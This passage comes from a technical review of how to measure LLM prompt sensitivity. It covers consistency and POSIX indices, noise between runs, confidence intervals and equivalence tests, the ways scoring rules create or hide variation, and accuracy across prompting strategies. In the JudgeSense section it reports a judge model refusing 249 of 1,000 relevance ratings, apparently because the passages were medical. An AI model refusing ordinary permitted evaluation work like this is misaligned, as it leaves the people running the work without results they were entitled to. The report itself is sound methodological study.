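Errica and colleagues pair sensitivity with consistency, which does need correct labels. It compares two items x and x′ of the same true class:

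consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − p′(c)|

They average this over all pairs in the class and recommend models with low sensitivity and high consistency. Consistency can give surprising results on its own. If "yes" is the right answer to all ten questions in the example, consistency is 0.58 for model A and 0.94 for model B. Model B scores higher because nine of its items have the same mix of two right labels and one wrong one, and the formula does not depend on which prompt caused the error. Errica and colleagues expect consistency to be most useful when sensitivity is fairly high, for example 0.1. When sensitivity is 0, consistency mostly reflects how hard the task is.

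A model that answers "yes" to everything would have ideal values on both measures. In a less extreme case from practice, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a sensitivity of only 0.043 with a simple prompt on Web of Science, a seven-class test, but its F1 score, which is similar to accuracy here, was 0.63.

POSIX, an index by Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), is based on probabilities instead of answers. Take N prompts x₁ to x_N with the same intent, and let yⱼ be the model's response to xⱼ and Lⱼ the number of tokens in it. For this set of prompts,

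ψ = [1 ÷ N(N − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × | ln [ P(yⱼ | xᵢ) ÷ P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ] |

Each term measures how much more or less likely a response becomes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. Suppose two phrasings of the library question both produce the one-token answer "33", with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.6 under the second. Both terms equal ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41, so ψ is 0.41 even though the answer is the same. POSIX is the average of ψ over all sets.

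Chatterjee and colleagues designed the index this way because accuracy does not distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer each time. POSIX also works for open-ended text, but an evaluator who receives only text from a commercial service can't compute it. It suits changes of wording better than changes of strategy, because a long chain of reasoning is unlikely after a prompt that asks only for the answer. As a result, ψ could be large even if both prompts led to the same final answer.

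| Measure | Needs | Model A | Model B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, standard deviation | Correct answers | 0 | 0 | Changes that cancel out across items |
| Lowest accuracy with one prompt | Correct answers | 70% | 70% | How the other prompts did |
| Share right under every prompt | Correct answers | 70% | 10% | How often the other items fail |
| Ambiguity | Answers only | 0 | 90% | Whether an answer is right |
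| PSS | Correct answers or quality scores | 0 | 0.60 | Switches between wrong answers |
| V_prompt | Correct answers | 0 | 0.20 | Switches between wrong answers |
| Sensitivity | Answers only | 0 | 0.83 | Whether an answer is right |
| POSIX | Token probabilities | Unknown | Unknown | Whether an answer is right |

### Subtracting the noise

An evaluator can compute every measure in the table from a single run of each prompt, but run-to-run noise then counts as prompt sensitivity. Suppose the prompt has no effect on a model, which has a 70% chance of getting each item right on every run. With three prompts and one run of each, V_prompt would average 0.14 and the PSS 0.42. Romanou and colleagues used single runs, so they describe their V_prompt as an upper bound. Their full formula has a third term for the variance between runs of the same prompt, which an evaluator can estimate only by repeating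 prompts.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase et al., 2026), repeated sampling accounted for 10.6% of the variance in the originality of models' output, and the prompt accounted for 36.4%. For the number of ideas, sampling accounted for 33.7% and the prompt for 4.2%. If an evaluator ran each prompt once and counted the ideas, the differences between prompts would therefore mostly be sampling noise.

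*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation across random seeds and across prompts separately, taking one standard deviation over ten seeds with a fixed prompt and another over 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two valid answers remain, the paper marks the standard deviation across seeds as undefined, because recording it as 0 would make refusal look like perfect stability.

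A simple method needs only one more run: send the identical prompt again and compare the two rates of disagreement. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this for 25 judge models, which decide whether other models' output is correct or good. They sent each item with wording 1, wording 1 again, wording 2, and wording 2 again. Their endpoint is

ΔJSS = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

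One task was to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Llama-3-8B gave the same rating in 66.8% of cases when the wording changed and in 100% when it stayed the same, so rewording lowered agreement by 33.2 percentage points. Repeating the prompt is necessary even at temperature 0. Bellibatlu and colleagues used that setting for all judges but one, and agreement between repeats still ranged from 63% to 100% across judges and tasks.

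Subtracting agreement across wordings from agreement across repeats can make a very noisy model look stable. On the same coherence task, one set-up of DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself in 62.8% of cases across wordings and in 63.0% across repeats. The difference is only 0.2 points, even though this judge changed its rating on more than a third of identical requests.

The reason is mathematical. Let p and q be the probabilities of each verdict under the two wordings. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability Σp², two runs of the second with probability Σq², and one run of each with probability Σpq. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

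expected ΔJSS = −½ Σ(p − q)²

Squaring the change in probability makes small shifts count for less. Suppose rewording lowers a judge's chance of saying "yes" from 70% to 50% on every item. Repeated runs agree 58% of the time with the first wording and 50% with the second, an average of 54%. Runs with different wordings agree 50% of the time, so rewording lowers agreement by only 4 points. If a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt reversed its verdict on 20% of items after rewording, agreement would fall by 20 points, even though the average size of the change in probability is the same in both cases.

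Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret any result where agreement between repeats is below 90%. They chose this limit after a pilot in which a wrong setting created enough noise to hide the whole effect. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software that manages a model's calls) instead of calling it directly, agreement between repeats on the coherence task fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the apparent effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. The judge appeared less sensitive to wording even though it had become less reliable. Running each wording often enough to estimate p and q for each item would allow them to be compared directly, but this costs more.

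### Confidence intervals

Even without noise between runs, measured accuracy is uncertain because a test set is only a sample of the questions a model might face. For an accuracy p on N independent items, the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/N], and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. An accuracy of 70% on 200 items has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the interval runs from about 64% to 76%.

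Comparing two prompts on the same items gives a more precise result than comparing them on different items, because the difficulty of the items largely cancels out. Let b be the share of items that only the first prompt gets right, c the share that only the second gets right, and N the number of items. The difference in accuracy is d = b − c, with a standard error of √[(b + c − d²)/N]. If b is 10% and c is 5% on 200 items, d is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 10.3 points. Treating the two results as if they came from different items would widen the margin of error from 5.3 points to almost 9.

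*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the gain from pairing and averaging with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models near 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach the usual significance level. Comparing the models item by item lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies when comparing two prompts on one model.

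These formulas treat items as independent, which they may not be. For example, Bellibatlu and colleagues' 250 relevance items came from only 50 search topics. One solution is the bootstrap, which involves drawing a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, recomputing the measure, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. All answers to one item must stay together in each draw, and keeping all items from one source together is also safer.

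A larger test set does not remove uncertainty about the wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts a formula from educational testing. For one model at a fixed temperature, a simplified version is

variance of mean accuracy = σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_both/(NV) + σ²_run/(NVR)

N is the number of items, V the number of wordings and R the number of runs. The third term covers differences in how particular wordings affect particular items. Every term except the second shrinks as N grows.

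Suppose the four variances are 0.15, 0.0009, 0.04 and 0.02. The second means that accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For an accuracy of 70%, the table compares the true standard error with the one from the simple formula.

| Design, one run each | Simple formula | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 wording | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
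| 10,000 items, 1 wording | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 items, 5 wordings | – | 1.8 points |

Using ten times as many items hardly improves the estimate but makes the simple interval look far more precise. Using five wordings helps much more and takes half as many calls. In Messing's tests on safety ratings and political texts, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety ratings, the choice of judge model contributed more to this gap than wording did.

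Messing's formula treats the wordings as a random sample from many equivalent ones. A developer, however, chooses between strategies such as zero-shot and chain-of-thought and wants to know the result for each. Messing therefore advises treating strategy as a separate factor in the design, so each strategy gets its own mean over its wordings.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show stability

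Cochran's Q tests whether a model's accuracy is the same under three or more prompts applied to the same items. Let Gⱼ be the number of items right with prompt j, and Lᵢ the number of prompts with which item i is right. For k prompts,

Q = (k − 1) × [ kΣGⱼ² − (ΣGⱼ)² ] ÷ [ kΣLᵢ − ΣLᵢ² ]

If accuracy is truly equal, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With three prompts, a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. For model B, every Gⱼ is 7, so the numerator is 3 × 147 − 21² = 0 and Q is 0. The test finds no difference at all, since it concerns total accuracy and not individual items. (For model A, the denominator is also 0 and Q is undefined.)

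A non-significant result can also mean that the test set was too small or the answers too variable. Bellibatlu and colleagues considered 87 of their results readable, but they call 36 of these uninformative because they were smaller than the smallest effect the data could reliably detect.

To show that two prompts' accuracies are practically equal, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, usually TOST (two one-sided tests). The evaluator first sets a margin, such as 2 points. One test must then rule out that the first prompt is better by 2 points or more, and the other that it is worse by 2 points or more. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −2 and +2 points. With too little data, the interval is too wide to conclude that the accuracies are equivalent.

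Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, applied both tests to eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test. One prompt contained only the question, one described an expert persona and a step-by-step method, and one limited the response to the letter of the answer. On 1,037 questions, Cochran's Q was not significant for any model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also passed all nine equivalence tests with a margin of 2 points. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with accuracies between 57% and 63%, passed none.

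The small models' failure doesn't show that they were sensitive to the prompt. If 30% of their answers switched between right and wrong from one prompt to the other, the standard error would be √(0.3/1,037) = 1.7 points. The 90% interval would then extend 2.8 points either way, which is too wide for them to pass even if their accuracy were exactly equal under both prompts.

Small samples can also suggest a difference between prompts that a larger sample does not show. On a single test of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, a significant difference (p = 0.010). On the larger set, all three accuracies were between 61% and 64%. When eight models are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 34% if the tests are independent.

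Passing an equivalence test doesn't show whether individual answers stay the same. If model B's pattern continued over 20,000 items, the model would easily pass with a margin of 2 points, even though 60% of its results would change between any two strategies.

### How many items and prompts

The number of items needed depends on how many are answered correctly under one prompt but not the other. The table gives approximate numbers for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The last column assumes that the true accuracies are equal.

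| Items that change correctness | Items to detect a 5-point difference | Items to show equivalence within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 2,100 |
| 20% | 620 | 4,300 |
| 30% | 930 | 6,400 |

If only 2% of items change, a test set of about 430 is enough to show equivalence, so very accurate models can pass on test sets of moderate size. Estimating the share of items that change takes fewer items. If the true share is 10%, 400 items are enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points.

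Three wordings are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. If accuracies across wordings are roughly normally distributed and three wordings give a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 1.0 to 12.6 points. If ten wordings give the same standard deviation, the interval runs from 1.4 to 3.7, and with thirty it runs from 1.6 to 2.7. Published studies have used between 10 and 30 wordings. Cao and colleagues wrote 10 paraphrases per query, Zhuo and colleagues used 12 prompts, and Errica and colleagues used 30 after finding that adding more hardly changed their results.

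Someone should also check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. When Mizrahi and colleagues had people review automatically generated instructions for two benchmarks, 10% failed the check on one and 16% on the other. Including such prompts would make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

For most purposes, ten wordings per strategy and 300 to 500 items seem a reasonable start, with one wording per strategy sent twice to measure noise. With three strategies and 300 items, that is 3 × 11 × 300 = 9,900 calls. A test of this size would detect large differences in accuracy and frequent changes of answer, but it could not show that two accuracies were within 2 points of each other unless answers changed on very few items.

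A pilot can show how to allocate the rest of the budget. In a pilot with 30 MMLU items, Messing found that wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the mean, far less than differences between items. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The best plan was to use all 200 available items first and then add wordings. At the larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using one wording throughout. Sending every prompt three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of the best plan. Repeats are therefore a poor way to estimate average accuracy, and a small subset of them is usually enough to measure the noise.

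## How scoring can create or hide variation

Rigid scoring means marking answers by exact matching, fixed extraction rules or the probabilities of option letters. It tests the form of an answer as well as its content, and the form often depends on the prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring caused much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. The models often gave the right answer under every prompt, but the marking program marked it correct under only some of them.

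### How a right answer loses its mark

Suppose three prompts ask the library question with different closing instructions, and the model always works out that 33 books are left. The table compares how two rigid rules and a judge model score the answers.

| Closing instruction | Reply | Whole reply must be "33" | Last number must be 33 | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number only. | 33 | Right | Right | Right |
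| Answer in a few words. | 33 books | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Answer in a sentence. | There are 33 books, down from 40. | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

If this happened on every question in a test, accuracy under the first rule would be 100%, 0% and 0%, even though the model solved every problem under every prompt.

Multiple-choice tests often use log-likelihood scoring instead, in which a program picks the option with the highest probability of being the next piece of text, without having the model write an answer. But one of Hua and colleagues' templates includes an instruction to reply "I have chosen option", followed by the choice. The most probable next piece of text is then presumably "I", so the program compares options that are all unlikely at that point. Pecher and colleagues found the same weakness in minimal prompts, but here it can arise even though the prompt states the task in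 full.

An evaluator can measure the effect of marking alone by storing a model's replies and marking them under two different rules. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One of them, RedSage-Bench, comes with several marking rules and no indication of which is official. Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match, because it usually gave the right letter first and then kept writing. GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% under both rules, so the apparent gap between the two models also depends on the rule.

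Scoring programs often fail to recognise correct answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern matching with a judge model's verdicts on replies from 36 open models. The models were told to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. People agreed with the judge in 97.5% of 3,212 checks. On open-ended mathematics, pattern matching lowered the accuracy of Llama-3 70B by 30 percentage points, almost entirely because the program found no answer to extract. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 29 points, mostly because its answers were too wordy to match the reference. On multiple-choice tests, pattern matching moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places in the ranking of the 36 models.

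Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested pattern matching only on replies to prompts that all specified the same format, so their results show how large marking errors can be but not how much those errors vary between prompts.

### Twelve templates, marked two ways

Hua and colleagues tested the effect across prompts by having GPT-4o paraphrase the usual prompts into 12 templates per benchmark, with one shared set for the multiple-choice tests. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and requested answer format. The study covered seven models, including four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral). The other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

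Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond. Their rigid method was log-likelihood scoring, which Hua and colleagues could apply only to the open models. The other three needed written answers. NarrativeQA asks about stories, and its rigid score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. MATH consists of competition problems, and a program checked the answers by rules. SimpleQA asks short factual questions and had no rigid method. For the comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the models' replies on all six benchmarks, using the question and the reference answer.

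The largest change was on ARC-Challenge. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25%, which is what guessing would give with four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, but this must be a mistake, because 12 values that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

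Rankings became steadier too. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rigid scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

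A correlation of 0.50 is still low. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.80, so the order on GPQA Diamond often changed by more than one such swap. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA Diamond with all seven models, but we can learn little about the open models from this figure. If the three commercial models always took the top three places in the same order and the four open models came in a random order, the average correlation would still be 0.82.

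On MATH, the rigid method was as stable as the judge. Its program simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it can accept 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. The MATH prompts also contained solved examples, which probably helped by showing the models how to mark their final answer. Rule-based scoring therefore doesn't have to create variation if the rules cover the forms models use in their answers.

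Hua and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the judge by rescoring ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini. The mean accuracies hardly changed, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.95 to 0.96. But the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across templates was 2.0 points when the model judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so a judge can add some variation.

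They also tested two older models to see whether newer ones had become more robust. Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.1 points with rigid scoring to 1.8 with the judge, and its mean accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. This suggests that rigid scoring had exaggerated prompt sensitivity in the older models as well.

### Answers that still changed

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their results support this for average accuracy under paraphrased prompts, but individual results were less stable in their human check.

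For each benchmark, three students each marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, and the majority verdict decided. The students' verdicts agreed well with the judge model's overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less well on NarrativeQA (0.67). The next table shows how often a question had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates.

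| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | – | 73% |

Hua and colleagues read the 73% as a sign that templates have minimal impact, but the other 27% of questions switched between right and wrong at least once. People marked the answers, so rigid scoring can't be the cause. On GPQA Diamond the share was 48%, although with 50 questions the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 62%. Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge varied by only half a point between templates, yet 14% of the sampled questions changed. As with model B in the previous section, gains on some questions offset losses on others.

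Not all of these changes come from the wording. Hua and colleagues didn't send any prompt twice, and a commercial model such as GPT-4.1-mini can give different answers to identical requests even with the greedy decoding they used. Inconsistent marking probably added some changes on NarrativeQA, where the students agreed with each other least. Neither explanation fits Gemma-2 on GPQA Diamond well, since greedy decoding on an open model should be nearly deterministic and the students agreed closely there. The questions are hard, so Gemma-2 may often have given several answers similar probabilities, making it easy for a change in wording to change its answer.

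The multiple-choice comparison also changed the output being marked, not just the marking method. Log-likelihood scoring ranks the options without a written reply, whereas the judge marks the model's written reply. The written reply isn't always the better measure of what a model knows. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% with log-likelihood scoring but 45.7% when a program extracted its answers from written replies. Qwen3.6 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 59.2% with log-likelihood scoring and 85.9% with extracted answers.

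The 12 templates were paraphrases, so the study tested sensitivity to wording and did not compare zero-shot, one-shot and chain-of-thought prompts. Switching to chain-of-thought makes automatic scoring harder than paraphrasing does, because the replies are longer and contain intermediate results that a program can mistake for the answer.

Berriche and colleagues compared zero-shot, four-shot and chain-of-thought prompts on a task in which models name the attack techniques that a report describes. The marking program read only the last line of each reply. Across ten models, the gap between the best and worst strategy reached 40 points, with a median of 7. Some models may have named the right techniques in their reasoning and left them out of the last line, but others may have reasoned their way to a different answer. Berriche and colleagues did not have a judge re-mark the same replies to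 tell these cases apart. The same problem arises with missing answers from Phi-4-Reasoning and misplaced answers on TruthfulQA, which the next section covers.

### Leaving out the answers a program can't read

Rigid scoring can also hide failures. Some evaluators drop unreadable replies and calculate accuracy only from the readable ones. In one task that Berriche and colleagues audited, models had to assign each software vulnerability to a standard category. Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to only 2 of 1,000 items, and both were right. The benchmark's program therefore reported 100% accuracy, but accuracy across all 1,000 items was 0.2%.

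Excluding replies that contain no answer can hide a difference between prompts. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with a short prompt and the other 20 incorrectly. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it answers 60 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and the remaining 25 replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Excluding those 25 gives 60/75, or 80%, so the two prompts look equally good even though the chain-of-thought prompt produces 20 fewer correct answers.

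In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), the program could not read 1.3% of replies. In nearly half of these, the model had given several contradictory answers. Others buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated a character endlessly. The paper calls these genuine model problems and therefore excludes them from the accuracy calculation. But if the model is at fault, the replies should count as wrong.

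### Rewording the judge's prompt

Rewording a judge model's prompt can also change its verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a small test in which two judges compared pairs of responses under two equivalent prompts, 20 times each. The response that won most often differed between the prompts for 2 of 10 questions with GPT-4o-mini and 3 of 10 with GPT-4.1-mini.

Bellibatlu and colleagues' JudgeSense benchmark tests this on a larger scale, with 880 items and 25 judges. Each task has five instruction wordings, and each item appears with two of them. On the two tasks that compare a pair of texts, the judge sees every pair in both orders, so a judge that always chooses the first text scores only 50%. As the previous section explained, the measure subtracts a judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts. The averages exclude judges whose repeated verdicts agree less than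 90% of the time.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

The measure makes some loss almost inevitable, so Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the average loss exceeded 2 points, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. They treated models from the same vendor as related because seven of the 25 judges came from one company. Coherence and factual accuracy passed this test, but the other two tasks did not, so it remains unclear whether rewording matters much for them.

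Most of the extra loss on coherence comes from the rating scale. A shift from 3 to 4 counts as a full disagreement, and five ratings offer more chances for such a shift than two labels do. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points, though a different cut-off would have given a different figure. The loss on coherence was still the largest of the four, but it was only about 1.3 times the loss on factual accuracy, down from three times.

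The first version of JudgeSense, whose data Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn, had a scoring flaw. Four of its five factual-accuracy prompts asked whether a response was correct, but the fifth asked whether it contained errors. A consistent judge would answer "yes" to one kind of question and "no" to the other, and the program counted that as a disagreement. All nine judges scored about 63% for agreement across wordings, and the similarity of their scores pointed to a fault in the test. Correcting for the reversed prompt raised agreement to about 90%. On the tasks that compared two texts, the better one always came first, so eight of the nine judges earned a perfect consistency score by always answering "A".

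The current version of JudgeSense doesn't refute Hua and colleagues. They reworded the prompts given to the models answering the questions but kept the judge's instructions fixed on each benchmark. Their judge also compared each answer with a reference answer, which is much easier than rating coherence from 1 to 5. JudgeSense has no task that involves comparison with a reference answer, so it can't show how much rewording the judge's instructions would change their scores. Their judge agreed closely with a second judge and with people, which suggests that the scores wouldn't change much on most of the benchmarks.

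JudgeSense is evidence against the broader claim that prompt sensitivity is mainly a scoring problem. Models reply with "yes", "no" or a single digit, which a program is unlikely to misread. On factual accuracy, Llama 4 Scout gave no malformed replies and repeated its verdict on identical prompts 99.4% of the time. But its verdicts under two wordings agreed only 89.2% of the time, so the model's decision itself changed on roughly a tenth of the items. Nobody independently checked that the paired wordings in the current version mean the same thing, though they look very close (for example, "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?").

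Format errors still affected some results in JudgeSense. On the relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no readable verdict in 417 of 1,000 calls. It refused to answer in 249 of these, probably because the passages were about medicine, and gave malformed replies in the other 168. Malformed replies were nearly three times as common under one wording as under the other, so the form of the replies caused much of this judge's apparent disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues left the result out of their averages because the judge's repeated verdicts agreed only 79% of the time.

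### When a format failure is the model's failure

A judge model can accept "There are 33 books, down from 40", but a stock-control program that expects a bare number may crash or record 40. If a change of prompt alters the answer's format in this way, it matters to a deployer whose software reads the output, even if the model solved the problem every time.

*PromptPort* (2026) scores models that extract camera and lens details from text, once with a strict parser and once after a program has repaired the format of their output. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, repair raised the score by 0.167 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deployers can expect the higher score only if they add a similar repair step.

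Repair can't recover an answer that the model never gave. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) tested data extraction from clinical notes. Sometimes a program found no structured data in a reply, mostly because the model had got stuck repeating itself. Such replies made up 45.5% of the format failures under prompts that asked for particular items but only 2.4% under open prompts, so the prompt also affects whether there is anything to repair.

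Some low scores result from the evaluator's mistakes. Berriche and colleagues followed one benchmark's instructions and limited GPT-5.4 to five tokens per answer, but the service rejects any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the marking program searched the error messages for the letters A to D, which produced an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. In another benchmark, the prompt specified the reply format "ANSWER: X", and Gemma-4 mostly repeated the X instead of replacing it with a letter. That is a weakness in the model, but a developer could avoid this failure by rewriting one line of the prompt.

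A format failure should count as a model failure if the prompt stated the format clearly, the settings allowed the model to follow it, and the software that will read the answers in practice can't use the reply even after any repair step. If people will read the answers, only a missing, contradictory or unintelligible answer should count as a failure. In both cases, the total should include the failed replies, with refusals listed separately from malformed output.

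## Open-weight models: accuracy under each strategy

Researchers often use open-weight models to study prompts because anyone can download them and run them with fixed settings. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options. They kept the solved examples the same and tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points, but for LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. Formatting also sometimes changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points under another.

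Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by the probabilities of the options. In a test by Hua and colleagues, this rigid method exaggerated the prompt sensitivity of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a related model, so the scoring may account for part of the 76-point difference that Sclar and colleagues found.

In 2024, Zhuo and colleagues gave four Qwen1.5 models 12 differently worded prompts with zero, one, three, five or seven solved examples. Item-level sensitivity to wording fell most between zero examples and one, even on ARC-Challenge, where examples did little to improve accuracy. Sclar and colleagues had found large gaps between formats with both one and five examples, so the first example seems to reduce sensitivity to wording without eliminating it.

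Newer models have superseded all of these. Both studies also measured how much wording matters within a strategy, and they provide less evidence about which strategy works best.

### The best strategy depends on the model and the task

Manik and Wang compared prompt strategies on seven newer models from Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 families. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, the three easiest levels of MATH, and TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice questions invite common misconceptions. Each model answered the same 238 items per benchmark with zero-shot, CoT and few-shot CoT prompts, which makes 84 conditions and almost 20,000 answers. They used 238 items because their MATH test set had only that many problems at those levels.

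Each cell below gives accuracy in percent for zero-shot, CoT and few-shot CoT, in that order. The TruthfulQA figures are from a corrected run.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH, levels 1–3 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 94.5, 89.1, 93.7 | 79.4, 78.2, 68.1 | 69.3, 64.3, 57.1 | 61.8, 40.3, 68.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 89.9, 89.1, 89.1 | 79.0, 79.0, 75.2 | 63.0, 66.8, 69.3 | 66.4, 47.1, 71.4 |
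| Gemma-4-E2B | 76.9, 76.9, 72.7 | 69.3, 68.5, 71.0 | 61.8, 58.0, 68.9 | 49.2, 51.7, 52.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6, 39.5, 48.7 | 78.2, 75.6, 80.7 | 58.4, 57.6, 61.3 | 12.6, 13.0, 19.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.5, 34.0, 52.5 | 79.0, 79.0, 81.9 | 21.8, 27.7, 63.9 | 10.9, 7.1, 13.9 |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 27.3, 26.9, 29.0 | 18.1, 21.0, 31.5 | 25.2, 22.3, 39.1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 30.3, 29.4, 27.7 | 4.2, 0.8, 2.1 | 3.8, 1.3, 2.9 | 9.7, 5.9, 0.8 |

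Few-shot CoT was the best strategy in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, zero-shot was the best in 8, and zero-shot and CoT tied in the other 3. Both Qwen models did best with few-shot CoT on every benchmark, but Gemma-4-26B-A4B did best with zero-shot on every benchmark except TruthfulQA.

Some of these wins are too small to mean much. Gemma-4-E4B's zero-shot lead on ARC is two items, and each item is worth 0.4 points. Gemma-4-26B-A4B's drop on ARC, from 94.5% with the zero-shot prompt to 89.1% with CoT, is more reliable. Its accuracy also fell on a larger set of 500 items, from 92.2% to 85.8%.

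The strategy also changes which model scores highest. On GSM8K, Gemma-4-26B-A4B came first of the seven models with the zero-shot prompt but fifth with few-shot CoT, behind both Qwen models and both smaller Gemma models.

For GSM8K and MATH, Manik and Wang added the rule "Reason in no more than 4 short steps" to every prompt, including the zero-shot one, so their results don't compare answering directly with reasoning first. The zero-shot and CoT prompts differed only in whether "Answer:" or "Let's think step by step" followed the question. This may be why the GSM8K scores for these two prompts were never more than 3.4 points apart.

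On ARC, as on TruthfulQA, every prompt limited the reply to one capital letter, so models could not write out the steps that the CoT prompt called for.

### Missing answers behind the gaps

Manik and Wang limited replies to 256 tokens on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, 512 on GSM8K and 1,024 on MATH. Reasoning models often write more than this before they answer. On GSM8K, Phi-4-Reasoning gave no readable final answer to 95.8% of items with the zero-shot prompt, 98.3% with CoT and 97.5% with few-shot CoT. Manik and Wang attribute this to long reasoning text and missing or badly formatted final answers, and warn against treating the scores as a measure of the model's mathematical ability.

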